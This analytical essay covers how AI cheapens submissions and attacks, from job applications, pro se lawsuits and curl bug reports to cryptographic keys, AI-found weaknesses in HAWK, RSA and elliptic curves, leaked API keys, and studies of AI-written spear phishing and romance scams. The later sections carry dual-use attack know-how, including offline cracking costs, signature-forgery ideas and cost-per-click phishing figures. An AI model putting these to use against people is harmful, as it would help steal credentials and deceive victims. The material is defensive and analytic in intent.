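On Freelancer.com, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate from employers' clicks that the number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. Since the number of hires per post hardly changed, each application's chance of success fell by 55%. Some of the increase in applications may have had causes other than ChatGPT. Workers used the website's own tool for 14% of the later applications, and Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe how many used ChatGPT elsewhere.

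Reported increases in the wider job market are smaller. LinkedIn's chief executive said that job seekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). The typical filled job attracted 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier, according to figures from the software company Workday repeated by a résumé-checking service (Past the Bots, 2026, *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)*). A shortage of jobs would also raise both numbers, so neither isolates the effect of AI.

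The evidence from American courts is stronger. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. People without lawyers had brought about 11% of these cases for years, but their share was 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives yearly counts of such suits: an average of about 23,000 from 2005 to 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025.

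Filing a federal suit costs $405, about twice the fee in most state courts, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. If that fee had been the main obstacle, easier drafting would have had little effect on the number of suits. The increase in filings suggests that drafting the papers, or paying a lawyer to draft them, had kept out more people than the fee had. Courts also waive the fee for some people who can't afford it, so not everyone faced that obstacle.

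Whether AI caused the increase is still in dispute. Shah and Levy found the increase mainly in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, where a language model would help most, and found no such rise in more complex types. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar jump in about 2.8 million filings that remained after adjusting for earlier trends and other differences between cases. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy's data can't prove the cause.

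Evidence from the documents only partly answers that objection. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 civil suits they examined in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection. This indicates how people wrote their complaints, but not how many would have sued anyway with a worse complaint or a borrowed template. Given the timing, the types of case and the style of the documents, AI probably explains a good part of the federal increase, but nobody has measured how much.

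### Caps, bans and the end of a bounty

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, with a few exceptions, and refused to consider applications that AI has substantially written. It was responding to a few extreme cases, with evidence that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). If NIH detects such writing after awarding a grant, it can end the grant and refer the researcher for possible misconduct.

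According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, so the cap affects few people. For those few, it restores some of the sorting that effort used to do, since someone with 40 drafts has to choose the best six. But the cap applies regardless of quality, so a researcher with seven good ideas can submit only six of them.

A cap also requires the gatekeeper to know who is applying. NIH knows because a university backs each proposal, but the maintainers of curl, a free program that moves data across the internet, often don't know who is sending them reports. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried when people began sending him false security reports written by AI. One report from May 2025 described a flaw in a function that did not exist and included a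 faked debugging session. Stenberg added a question asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day.

At that time curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for a genuine security flaw. About one report in six had once been genuine, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 was. Stenberg couldn't raise c in the rule p × v > c, so he cut v by ending the payments at the end of January.

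Ending the payments didn't reduce the number of reports for long, but their quality improved. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that false reports were no longer a problem and that the share of confirmed flaws had recovered to 15% or 16%. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, since almost every reporter was now using AI, though the end of the bounty may have driven away people who were only after the money.

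In September 2025 the project was receiving three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). By late May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day (post quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*), and during one stretch in October it received about ten a day (Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*).

Stenberg (2026) explained in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours or days to assess. If ten reports arrived in a day and each took four hours, they would take 40 hours in total, or nearly six hours for each of the seven people on the security team in 2025. Accurate reports take longer than bad ones because the team can't dismiss them at a glance.

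The project therefore tried to spread the work by telling people, from 26 October, to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The project also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, whether or not they used AI.

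A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying back $20 if the bug turned out to be real. This would discourage people from inventing bugs, since senders would profit only if more than half of their reports were right. It would not discourage them from sending accurate reports in bulk. In November, Anthropic's automatic scanner sent curl 45 reports at once, and 41 identified real problems. Under this scheme, the sender would have made a profit of $370.

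### When more volume is a gain

Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument for ordeals requires that the ordeal burden the wrong applicants substantially more than the right ones, and paperwork often fails this condition. Suppose a benefits form takes an accountant 9 units of effort, and takes someone who is ill and reads poorly 110. If the accountant would gain 10 units from the benefit and the sick person 100, the accountant applies and the sick person doesn't. Software that fills in the form for both of them removes a barrier that was selecting the wrong person. Mowshowitz's point that some arrangements depend on friction holds only where the friction was keeping out people who should be kept out.

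Some of the new lawsuits may come from people in the sick person's position. Georgetown Law's response raises the possibility that AI is helping people without lawyers reach court and perhaps win. Cohen-Sasson found that the complaints with signs of AI did not come only from people who sue repeatedly, as we would expect if the effort of filing had been keeping out people with a single grievance.

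For the gatekeeper, the decision to read another submission resembles the attacker's decision to make another attempt. Let q be the share of submissions that are valid, b the benefit of acting on a valid one, and r the cost of reading one. On average, reading is worthwhile when

q × b > r.

At four hours per report, finding one genuine flaw in curl took 24 hours before AI, when one report in six was genuine. It took 80 to 120 hours at the worst point, and about 26 hours by April 2026. The time per genuine flaw was then almost the same as before AI, but there were many more reports, so the same few people had to spend many more hours on them.

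The benefit per report has since fallen. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team confirmed five of the 45 problems that Anthropic's scanner labelled as security flaws, and all five were of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg observes that AI tends to find problems that no user has run into, and he is considering leaving the scheme. But he rejects ignoring such reports, because some describe real weaknesses in software that runs on billions of devices.

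For the courts, the important unknown is q. Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. If that rate still held, the 18,490 suits in 2025 above the old average would include about 740 wins and 17,750 losses. Whether these extra suits do more good than harm depends on how much a remedy is worth to the 740 winners and how much time the losing suits take from judges and defendants.

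The old rate may not hold. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says such plaintiffs still very rarely win. The article also mentions research that found little effect on outcomes, and other data suggesting that courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often. A loss doesn't prove that the complaint had no merit, because people without lawyers also lose through procedural mistakes.

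Jobs differ from lawsuits and bugs because the number of places is fixed. A court can grant a remedy to every plaintiff who deserves one, and a project can repair every real bug, so extra submissions may reveal harm that nobody had reported. A business that wants one programmer will hire one, whether 29 people apply or 63. Extra applications may include a better candidate, but employers on Freelancer.com never seriously considered most of them. With public comments, an agency that receives the same argument ten thousand times can answer it once, if it can recognise the copies and doesn't treat their number as a vote.

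In all these cases, much depends on whether reading, like writing, comes to take less effort. NIH prevents this by forbidding its reviewers to use AI for their critiques. At curl, the maintainers already use AI to check proposed code, and it often catches mistakes people missed. But Stenberg, in *ignore the slop*, says it also misses things people catch and isn't good enough to replace them. Until it is, each additional report will take some of a maintainer's time, even if it took the sender almost none.

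## Keys and codes: whether a program can work them out

A language model that writes a good grant proposal in a minute is no better than a ten-line script at guessing a random number. As models improve, they get better at puzzles and forms because understanding helps with those tasks. It doesn't help with guessing a randomly chosen code, because every guess is equally likely to be right.

### Guessing a random secret

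Suppose a bank picks a code at random from N equally likely possibilities. Anyone who makes k different guesses succeeds with probability k/N, whatever order they guess in. Skill could help only by showing that some values are likelier than others, and here none are. Engineers measure the size of such a secret by its entropy in bits,

H = log₂ N.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, or about 20 bits.

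If the bank permits 100 guesses at a six-digit code, a guesser has a 100 in 1,000,000 chance, or 1 in 10,000, of finding it. That limit may still be too generous. If the account holds $2,000, the rule p × v > c makes the attempt worthwhile whenever the 100 guesses together cost less than 20 cents. An attacker who makes 100 guesses for each of 10,000 customers has a 63% chance of getting into at least one account. Allowing only five guesses cuts the chance per account to 1 in 200,000.

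With a long random key, a limit on guesses hardly matters. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and on average a search finds the right one halfway through. At 10^18 guesses a second, this takes

(1.7 × 10^38) ÷ 10^18 = 1.7 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^12 years,

which is nearly 400 times the age of the universe. A machine a million times faster would still need about five million years.

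All these figures are for secrets chosen at random. A customer who uses a birthday as a four-digit PIN is choosing from at most 366 of the 10,000 possible values. A birthday, like a mother's maiden name, may also be in public records. A password that somebody made up is partly a capability-gap barrier too, because a better guesser needs fewer tries.

### Guessing against a stolen file

A limit on guesses works only if every guess goes through the gatekeeper. Well-run websites store a hash of each customer's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a customer logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file of hashes can test guesses the same way on their own computers, as fast as those computers allow, without the site locking the account.

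The table compares 100 guesses at a login page with an unlimited search at ten billion guesses a second, a rate that a good graphics card can reach against a fast hash.

| Random secret | Possibilities | Chance in 100 online guesses | Average offline search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 10^6 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 seconds |
| Eight lower-case letters | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1 in 2 billion | 10 seconds |
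| 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1 in 3 × 10^36 | 5 × 10^20 years |

A site can slow the offline search by choosing a hash that takes longer to compute. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, the average search for the eight letters grows from ten seconds to about 330 years on one processor, or four months on a thousand. Finding a six-digit code would still take less than a day on average. Short codes are safe only while the gatekeeper limits the number of guesses, which is why banks let them expire after a few minutes.

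### Logging in without sending the secret

Passwords and texted codes of any length are also vulnerable because customers have to send them to log in, and may send them to the wrong site. A hardware token avoids this by sending a signature instead. A passkey works the same way, but a phone, computer or password manager stores the private key. Both follow a web standard called WebAuthn, under which registration happens once and the other three steps happen at every login.

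1. Registration. The bank's site sends its name, say bank.example, to the browser. The browser checks that the name fits the address it is connected to and passes it to the token. The customer touches the token, which creates a new key pair for that name alone. It keeps the private key and returns the public key, which the bank stores with the account.
2. Challenge. When the customer returns to log in, the bank sends a new random number, long enough that it will never come up twice.
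3. Signature. The browser adds the address of the page that asked for the login and passes everything to the token. The token looks for a key that it made for that site. If it has one and the customer touches it, it signs the challenge and the address together.
4. Check. The bank uses the stored public key to check the signature. It also confirms that the signed data contain the number it has just sent and its own address.

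Suppose a convincing e-mail leads the customer to bank-login.example. Even if the page is a perfect copy and fools the customer, the browser gives the token the page's real address. The token has no key for that address, so it can't sign. If the imitation site did obtain a signature, the bank would reject it because the signed address would be wrong. A texted code has no address attached, so an imitation site can collect it and pass it to the bank within seconds.

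This protection depends on the browser reporting the correct address, so it doesn't help on a computer that an attacker controls. It also depends on the browser correctly identifying the site it has reached, which it does using certificates signed with private keys.

A program that recorded every earlier login would have old challenges and their signatures, but none of those signatures would be valid for a new challenge. A thief who copied the bank's file would find public keys instead of password hashes, so there would be no short secret to guess. In principle, though, a program could work out each private key from its public key.

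### What a public key gives away

The best-known public-key system is RSA, which dates from 1978. In a toy version, the owner picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with a second number, here also 3. The owner then calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and finds a number that, when multiplied by the published 3 and divided by 20, leaves a remainder of 1. That number, 7, is the private key.

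To sign the message "4", the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can check this signature with the public numbers, 3 and 33. They raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message.

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can repeat the owner's calculation and get 7. The only protection is that splitting a number becomes very laborious when it has more than 600 digits, as it does in a 2048-bit key. The attacker can do all this work offline, with no limit on tries. A Scientific American article on factoring explains that checking a proposed answer takes a single division.

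Another widely used family of systems relies on elliptic curves. The owner starts from a fixed public point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times, using a rule defined for adding points. The final point is the public key, and the number of additions is the private key. Most passkeys and hardware tokens use a curve called P-256.

*Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) shows that a public key contains enough information to work out the private one. It describes a quantum program that takes only a 2048-bit RSA number and returns one of its prime factors with a probability of at least 99%, under a mild condition on the primes. A second program does the equivalent for the elliptic curve P-256. Both programs come with proofs, but no existing quantum computer could run either program.

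The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break a 2048-bit RSA key has shrunk. The estimate was a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, in 2012 and 20 million by 2019, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. In May 2025, a Google researcher lowered it to under one million, with a running time of under a week, according to The Quantum Insider's *Google Researcher Lowers Quantum Bar to Crack RSA Encryption* (2025). The latest reduction came from better algorithms and better designs for machines that nobody had yet built.

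None of this applies to a random code that a bank stores and compares. Public information doesn't contain the code, so no calculation can extract it. Two common uses of shared secrets are partial exceptions, though. An authenticator app calculates its six-digit codes from a longer secret, so someone who collected enough codes could in principle search for the secret that produced them. Programs also often use a public key to send a random shared key. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes encrypting a file with a shared key and then encrypting that key with RSA. Anyone who breaks the RSA key can then read the shared key.

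For many public-key systems, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that how hard that problem is remains an open question. In that respect these systems resemble the CAPTCHA, which also relied on a problem nobody had yet solved. The evidence that factoring is hard is much better, since people have studied it for about 350 years, according to *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post on SMBlog by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin. But that evidence still consists of failed attempts, and in 2026 AI systems began to make some successful ones.

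### AI-assisted attacks before December

Cryptographers rate a system by how much work the best known attack requires. A rating of b bits means the attack takes about 2^b operations, so a new attack that needs 1,000 times fewer operations than the previous best lowers the rating by about ten bits. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that 128 bits is the usual minimum. The US standards agency NIST gives that rating to P-256 and to RSA with 3072-bit keys.

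In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature system then competing to become a NIST standard. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that two years of expert review had missed. On its *Frontier Red Team* page, Anthropic gives more credit to the researcher who worked with the model. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a private key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, which takes a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the system.

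On 6 November, Google DeepMind announced results on 1024-bit RSA, a key size that few modern systems still accept. AI agents found two weaknesses, guided by human researchers including the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé.

The first weakness lets an attacker forge a signature without finding the private key. In the toy system above, the signature on "4" is 16 and the signature on "2" is 29. Multiplying the two signatures and taking the remainder after division by 33 gives 2, a valid signature on "8", although the owner never signed that message. Real systems prevent this by adding fixed data, known as padding, to each message before signing it. *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (Schneier, 2026) describes an earlier forgery against a 1024-bit key that took 1,380 years of processor time and worked only on signatures without padding.

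Padding protects less than experts had assumed. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, explains that padding adds no protection once the attacker can choose about half of the block being signed. In a simulation, the agents' program forged a signature with 3.5 times less computing than an earlier academic attack on the same test key, and with less than a thousandth of the computing needed to factor the key. Forgery is harder if the attacker controls only 32 bytes of the block, but DeepMind estimates its new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous best.

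The attacker also needs a device that will sign whatever they send. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one forgery took four billion requests. A server that signs 1,000 messages a second would sign that many in about 46 days. A hardware token that needs a touch for each signature would take 127 years at one touch a second. A limit on signing requests can therefore stop this forgery, just as a limit on guesses protects a six-digit code.

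The second weakness helps an attacker who wants to factor many keys of the same length, because one large calculation done in advance leaves only a smaller one for each key. In the earlier notation for attack campaigns, the large calculation is the set-up cost F and the smaller one is part of c. DeepMind's method makes each additional 1024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to factor, on average.

| Attack | Saving over the best earlier attack | Bits lost |
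|---|---|---|
| RSA-1024 forgery, attacker chooses half the block | 3.5 times | 2 |
| RSA-1024 forgery, attacker chooses 32 bytes | 1,600 times (estimate) | 11 |
| Each additional RSA-1024 key in a batch | 30 times | 5 |
| HAWK, smallest test version | 67 million times | 26 |

The RSA losses are small enough that longer keys can make up for them. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that 2048-bit and larger keys remain secure. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, records that the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored by September had 896 bits. HAWK is more worrying because one insight did more damage than decades of faster computers would have. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, faster computers would take 52 years to cause a loss of 26 bits.

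### What the December statements disclosed

In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. According to Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026), Germany's cybersecurity agency said on 30 November that it was reviewing the claim. The day before, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found no published factoring method and no demonstration on a key of realistic size.

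On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the encryption rules for the country's most sensitive networks, told the owners of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These are public-key systems that rely on problems believed to be hard even for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a separate statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed that the discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat.

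Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) says that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so correcting a programming error won't remove them. The companies reported them to the US government, which referred to them in its announcement of 2 December. The companies also said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

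The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they restricted access to the findings. They also didn't name the affected algorithms or give the cost of an attack. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long it would take to break a single key, or whether a criminal could do it or only a wealthy government.

A few days before the statement, Anthropic had published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advice as a response to those papers. The statement also corrected this plausible mistake, with the companies saying that the lattice papers and the withheld weaknesses are unrelated.

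### Which keys the weaknesses affect

In its technical advice, the NSA asks operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The agency doesn't list RSA, and it permits 2048-bit RSA where older equipment needs it. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agency mentioned no advance in building quantum ones.

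Hurst is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits. He would expect the same list whether or not there was a new attack. His objection is fair if the list is the only evidence, but it doesn't explain what browser makers did next.

A browser trusts a website's key because a chain of certificates links it to one of a few root certificates. The root certificates authenticate intermediate ones, which authenticate individual sites. Someone who can forge an intermediate certificate's signature can impersonate any site. Garrett reports that Google's Chrome will soon reject intermediate certificates that use P-256 but keep accepting those that use 2048-bit RSA. NIST rates P-256 as the stronger of the two, with 128 bits of security against 112 for 2048-bit RSA. Garrett takes Chrome's plan as a sign that P-256 is now the weaker. Mozilla,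 which makes Firefox, has also announced a move away from P-256.

Valsorda's reading is therefore more likely, though only the small group who know the findings could confirm it. Chrome still accepts P-256 certificates for individual sites, which suggests that an attack would still take substantial resources.

Most of the public evidence about 2048-bit RSA is reassuring. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times as saying that the discovery doesn't affect RSA. SMBlog argues that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, though DeepMind's batch method is a modest exception. But *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote "we were briefed on something" and told organisations to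 assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Prince was advising people on what to replace, so he had reason to include more than was known to be vulnerable. The 5 December statement doesn't establish whether RSA is affected.

If P-256 is weak, the consequences depend on who can see the public key. A website normally keeps a passkey's public key in its own files, so an attacker would have to obtain it before trying to work out the private key. Some early Bitcoin wallets reveal their public keys to everyone, and whoever can sign with the private key can spend the money. Bitcoin uses a different 256-bit curve, which Garrett thinks may share the weakness. Tsai quotes a report that four wallets, untouched since Bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoin to newer address formats within hours of the NSA's warning.

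Forged certificates would also threaten passkeys. An attacker who could forge a certificate for bank.example and redirect the customer's connection could run an imitation site that the browser would accept as bank.example. The token would then find the right key and sign the login challenge.

### Why the new standards escape

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a shared key, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. In both, the public key is roughly a long list of equations in the secret numbers, with a small random error added to each. The elimination method taught in school would solve the equations if they had no errors, but each step enlarges the errors until they hide the answer.

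Neither standard uses factoring or elliptic curves, so a shortcut for those problems doesn't apply to them. The companies say in their statement that the new standards rely on different mathematical principles that do not share the weaknesses. Outsiders can't check this claim against methods that remain secret, but the NSA's conduct supports it. The NSA has told the operators of military networks to adopt ML-KEM quickly, which it would hardly do if it knew of a practical attack.

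The public key still determines the private key, however, so the new systems also depend on a problem staying hard to solve. Anthropic's lattice papers slightly weakened the case that it will, and the company said the papers left it somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. SMBlog calls the result academically interesting but of little practical relevance, because using it would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. HAWK, which relied on a different lattice problem, also seemed sound until July.

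### The timetable for replacing old keys

Governments began planning the change because of quantum computers, years before AI systems found anything. The table shows how the main dates have moved.

| Who | Earlier plan | Plan on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Finish by 2035 | Finish by 2030 |
| New purchases for US national security systems | Post-quantum from 1 January 2027 | Same date, with advice to accelerate at once |
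| British organisations with the most critical systems | Priority work done by 1 January 2031 | Same date |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "Several years out" | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |

The 2035 goal comes from a presidential memorandum and the NSA's plans of 2022, which Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) describes. Earlier in 2026, an executive order had already brought the federal deadline forward to 2030, according to Otto, who adds that Google had set itself a target of 2029. The December findings therefore didn't cause the largest change in the table. Their clearest effect is on the two companies that know what the weaknesses are, which gave themselves about seven months at most. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft,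 urged everyone else to move as soon as possible but set no date.

Deadlines of this kind have a poor record. Hurst notes that the US government ordered its agencies to sign their internet domain records by December 2009, and that NIST can still find unsigned federal domains nearly seventeen years later. The recommended algorithm has also changed. SMBlog reports that the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, then in 2015 advised those that hadn't moved to save their money for post-quantum systems. Organisations that ignored the 2005 advice may now be better off than those that followed it.

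Encrypted messages are the most urgent case, because an adversary can record them today and read them once an attack exists. Logins don't have this problem, because a signature on a login challenge from 2026 is useless in 2040. A bank can therefore safely wait to replace its customers' keys until just before an attack becomes practical, but that time is hard to predict while the attack methods are secret. Valsorda adds that a login system becomes safe only when it no longer accepts any vulnerable key, so adding a stronger key alongside the vulnerable ones doesn't help.

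Hardware slows this down. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256, and that RSA signing on them is much slower. He suggests deciding whether to keep them by comparing the cost of breaking P-256 by calculation with the cost of extracting a private key from the chip, which is at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If calculation costs more, a weak key inside a chip is still safer than a strong key on an ordinary disk, where a thief can copy it; if it costs less, the chip needs replacing. A bank could start accepting post-quantum signatures with one software update, but every customer with an older token would need a new one and would have to register it before the bank could delete the old public key.

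## Stolen, leaked and lent secrets

New algorithms protect a key from being calculated, but they don't stop its owner from publishing it by mistake or giving it to a stranger. A program that could never work out a secret can therefore still obtain it. It may find the secret in a public file or trick the holder into revealing it, or the owner may lend it the secret. The program may also get in by a route that the gatekeeper guards less well.

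Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from the year to October 2025. Intruders began with stolen credentials, such as passwords and keys, in 13% of them, down from 22% a year earlier. Part of that fall comes from a new category for intruders who trick staff in live conversation; under the old method the figure would have been 16%. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 31%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this is the first time in the report's 19-year history that credential theft has not ranked first. Intruders still used stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other method of entry that Verizon tracked. These percentages exclude employees' own mistakes and misuse, and they describe only the cases that Verizon's contributors saw.

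### Keys left in public files

A program that uses an online service usually identifies itself with an API key, a long random string that works like a password. Programmers often paste the key into their code while testing and forget to remove it before they publish. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, keeps earlier versions, so deleting the key later doesn't remove it from those versions.

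The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before and up from 11 million in 2021. The company says published code changes grew by 43%, so leaks per change seem to have fallen slightly. Changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets about twice as often.

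*Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) used an automated scanner on open-source Android projects and flagged 803,293 generic API keys and 26,179 private keys. Many were in settings files and files generated by build tools rather than in handwritten code. The scanner recognises strings that look like secrets, so neither count shows how many still gave access to anything.

Secrets leak when they are stored badly, and exploiting leaks takes little skill because simple pattern-matching tools can search GitHub around the clock. More capable tools can find more secrets. In Carlini and colleagues' test on the Enron e-mails, a language model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional scanner. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) applies language models to finding credentials in code, where owners can use them to find their own leaks before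 others do.

A gatekeeper can also cancel a leaked key, making the copy useless. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of credentials exposed on websites, notes that Google Cloud automatically disables some leaked keys. It also cites a report of 12,000 working keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data, so a model may have been trained on a secret before anyone asks it to look for one.

The higher leak rate in AI-assisted code may come from people publishing programs they haven't read closely. A more capable assistant could notice a key left in the code and warn them. Better models may increase leaks by producing more code, or reduce them by writing it more carefully. The vendor's figures don't separate the two effects.

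### Deceiving the holder

Randomness doesn't protect a password once its holder types it into the wrong page. The holder has misjudged who is asking for it, and a program that writes persuasively can induce that mistake.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 people in four groups with phishing e-mails, which imitate a trustworthy sender to get the reader to follow a link. Generic e-mails drew clicks from 12% of recipients. E-mails that human experts tailored to each recipient drew clicks from 54%, as did e-mails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. When a person helped the AI, the rate was 56%. The groups, of roughly 25 people each, were too small to rank the three tailored methods, but all three clearly beat the generic e-mails.

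Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Their program searched the web for each employee's address, and language models turned the results into a profile and then a tailored e-mail.

| Type of e-mail | Delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
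| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give a click rate of 10.0% for the AI-tailored e-mails because, for that figure, they divide by messages sent instead of messages delivered. The university had warned its staff about the exercise, which probably lowered all the rates, and had set its spam filter to let the messages through, which raised them. A reader who clicks may also still stop at the login page, before anything is stolen.

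The two studies disagree on the comparison with people, which matters more than the absolute rates. One reason may be that Czybik and colleagues used models small enough to run on their own computers, to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services. Neither study tested anything close to current models.

However, the AI was already cheaper than a person for personal deception. Czybik and colleagues put its cost at about $0.03 per e-mail, or roughly $0.30 per click. The researcher who wrote the manual messages spent seven minutes on each, or about 29 minutes per click, which would cost nearly $1 even at $2 an hour. Hiring people is still the cheapest way to get past a new puzzle.

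More personal information didn't always make the messages more effective. The employees with the most public information clicked on only 6.3% of the tailored AI messages, about half the rate of the others. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 American workers how they would respond to simulated phishing e-mails written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% when the message named only their workplace to 43.0% when it also mentioned their duties, a colleague and a shared project. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did requests that would normally come through another channel. The participants knew the messages were fake, so the percentages don't predict real clicks, but the results suggest that a model that makes fewer mistakes about a person's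 work would deceive more people.

Longer conversations also seem to favour machines. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied scams in which criminals build a romantic or friendly relationship before asking for money. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were people. They complied with the AI's requests 46% of the time and with the human operators' 18% of the time. The sample is small. The same skill at getting people to comply would help an impostor who wants a password.

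Attackers also use the telephone. Verizon reports that in companies' own phishing drills, the typical success rate was close to 2% for calls and text messages, compared with 1.4% for e-mail. The figure for calls and texts is based on only 35 campaigns. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes an earlier system, ViKing, which combines a language model with synthetic speech and got sensitive information out of people in controlled tests.

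Better models help defenders too. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 e-mails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which classified 97.25% correctly and raised no false alarms. However, mail filters don't cover phone calls and may not cover private chat messages.

### Help desks, phone numbers and session cookies

People lose phones and forget passwords, so nearly every gatekeeper needs another way to let them in. An attacker can then try whichever way is easiest.

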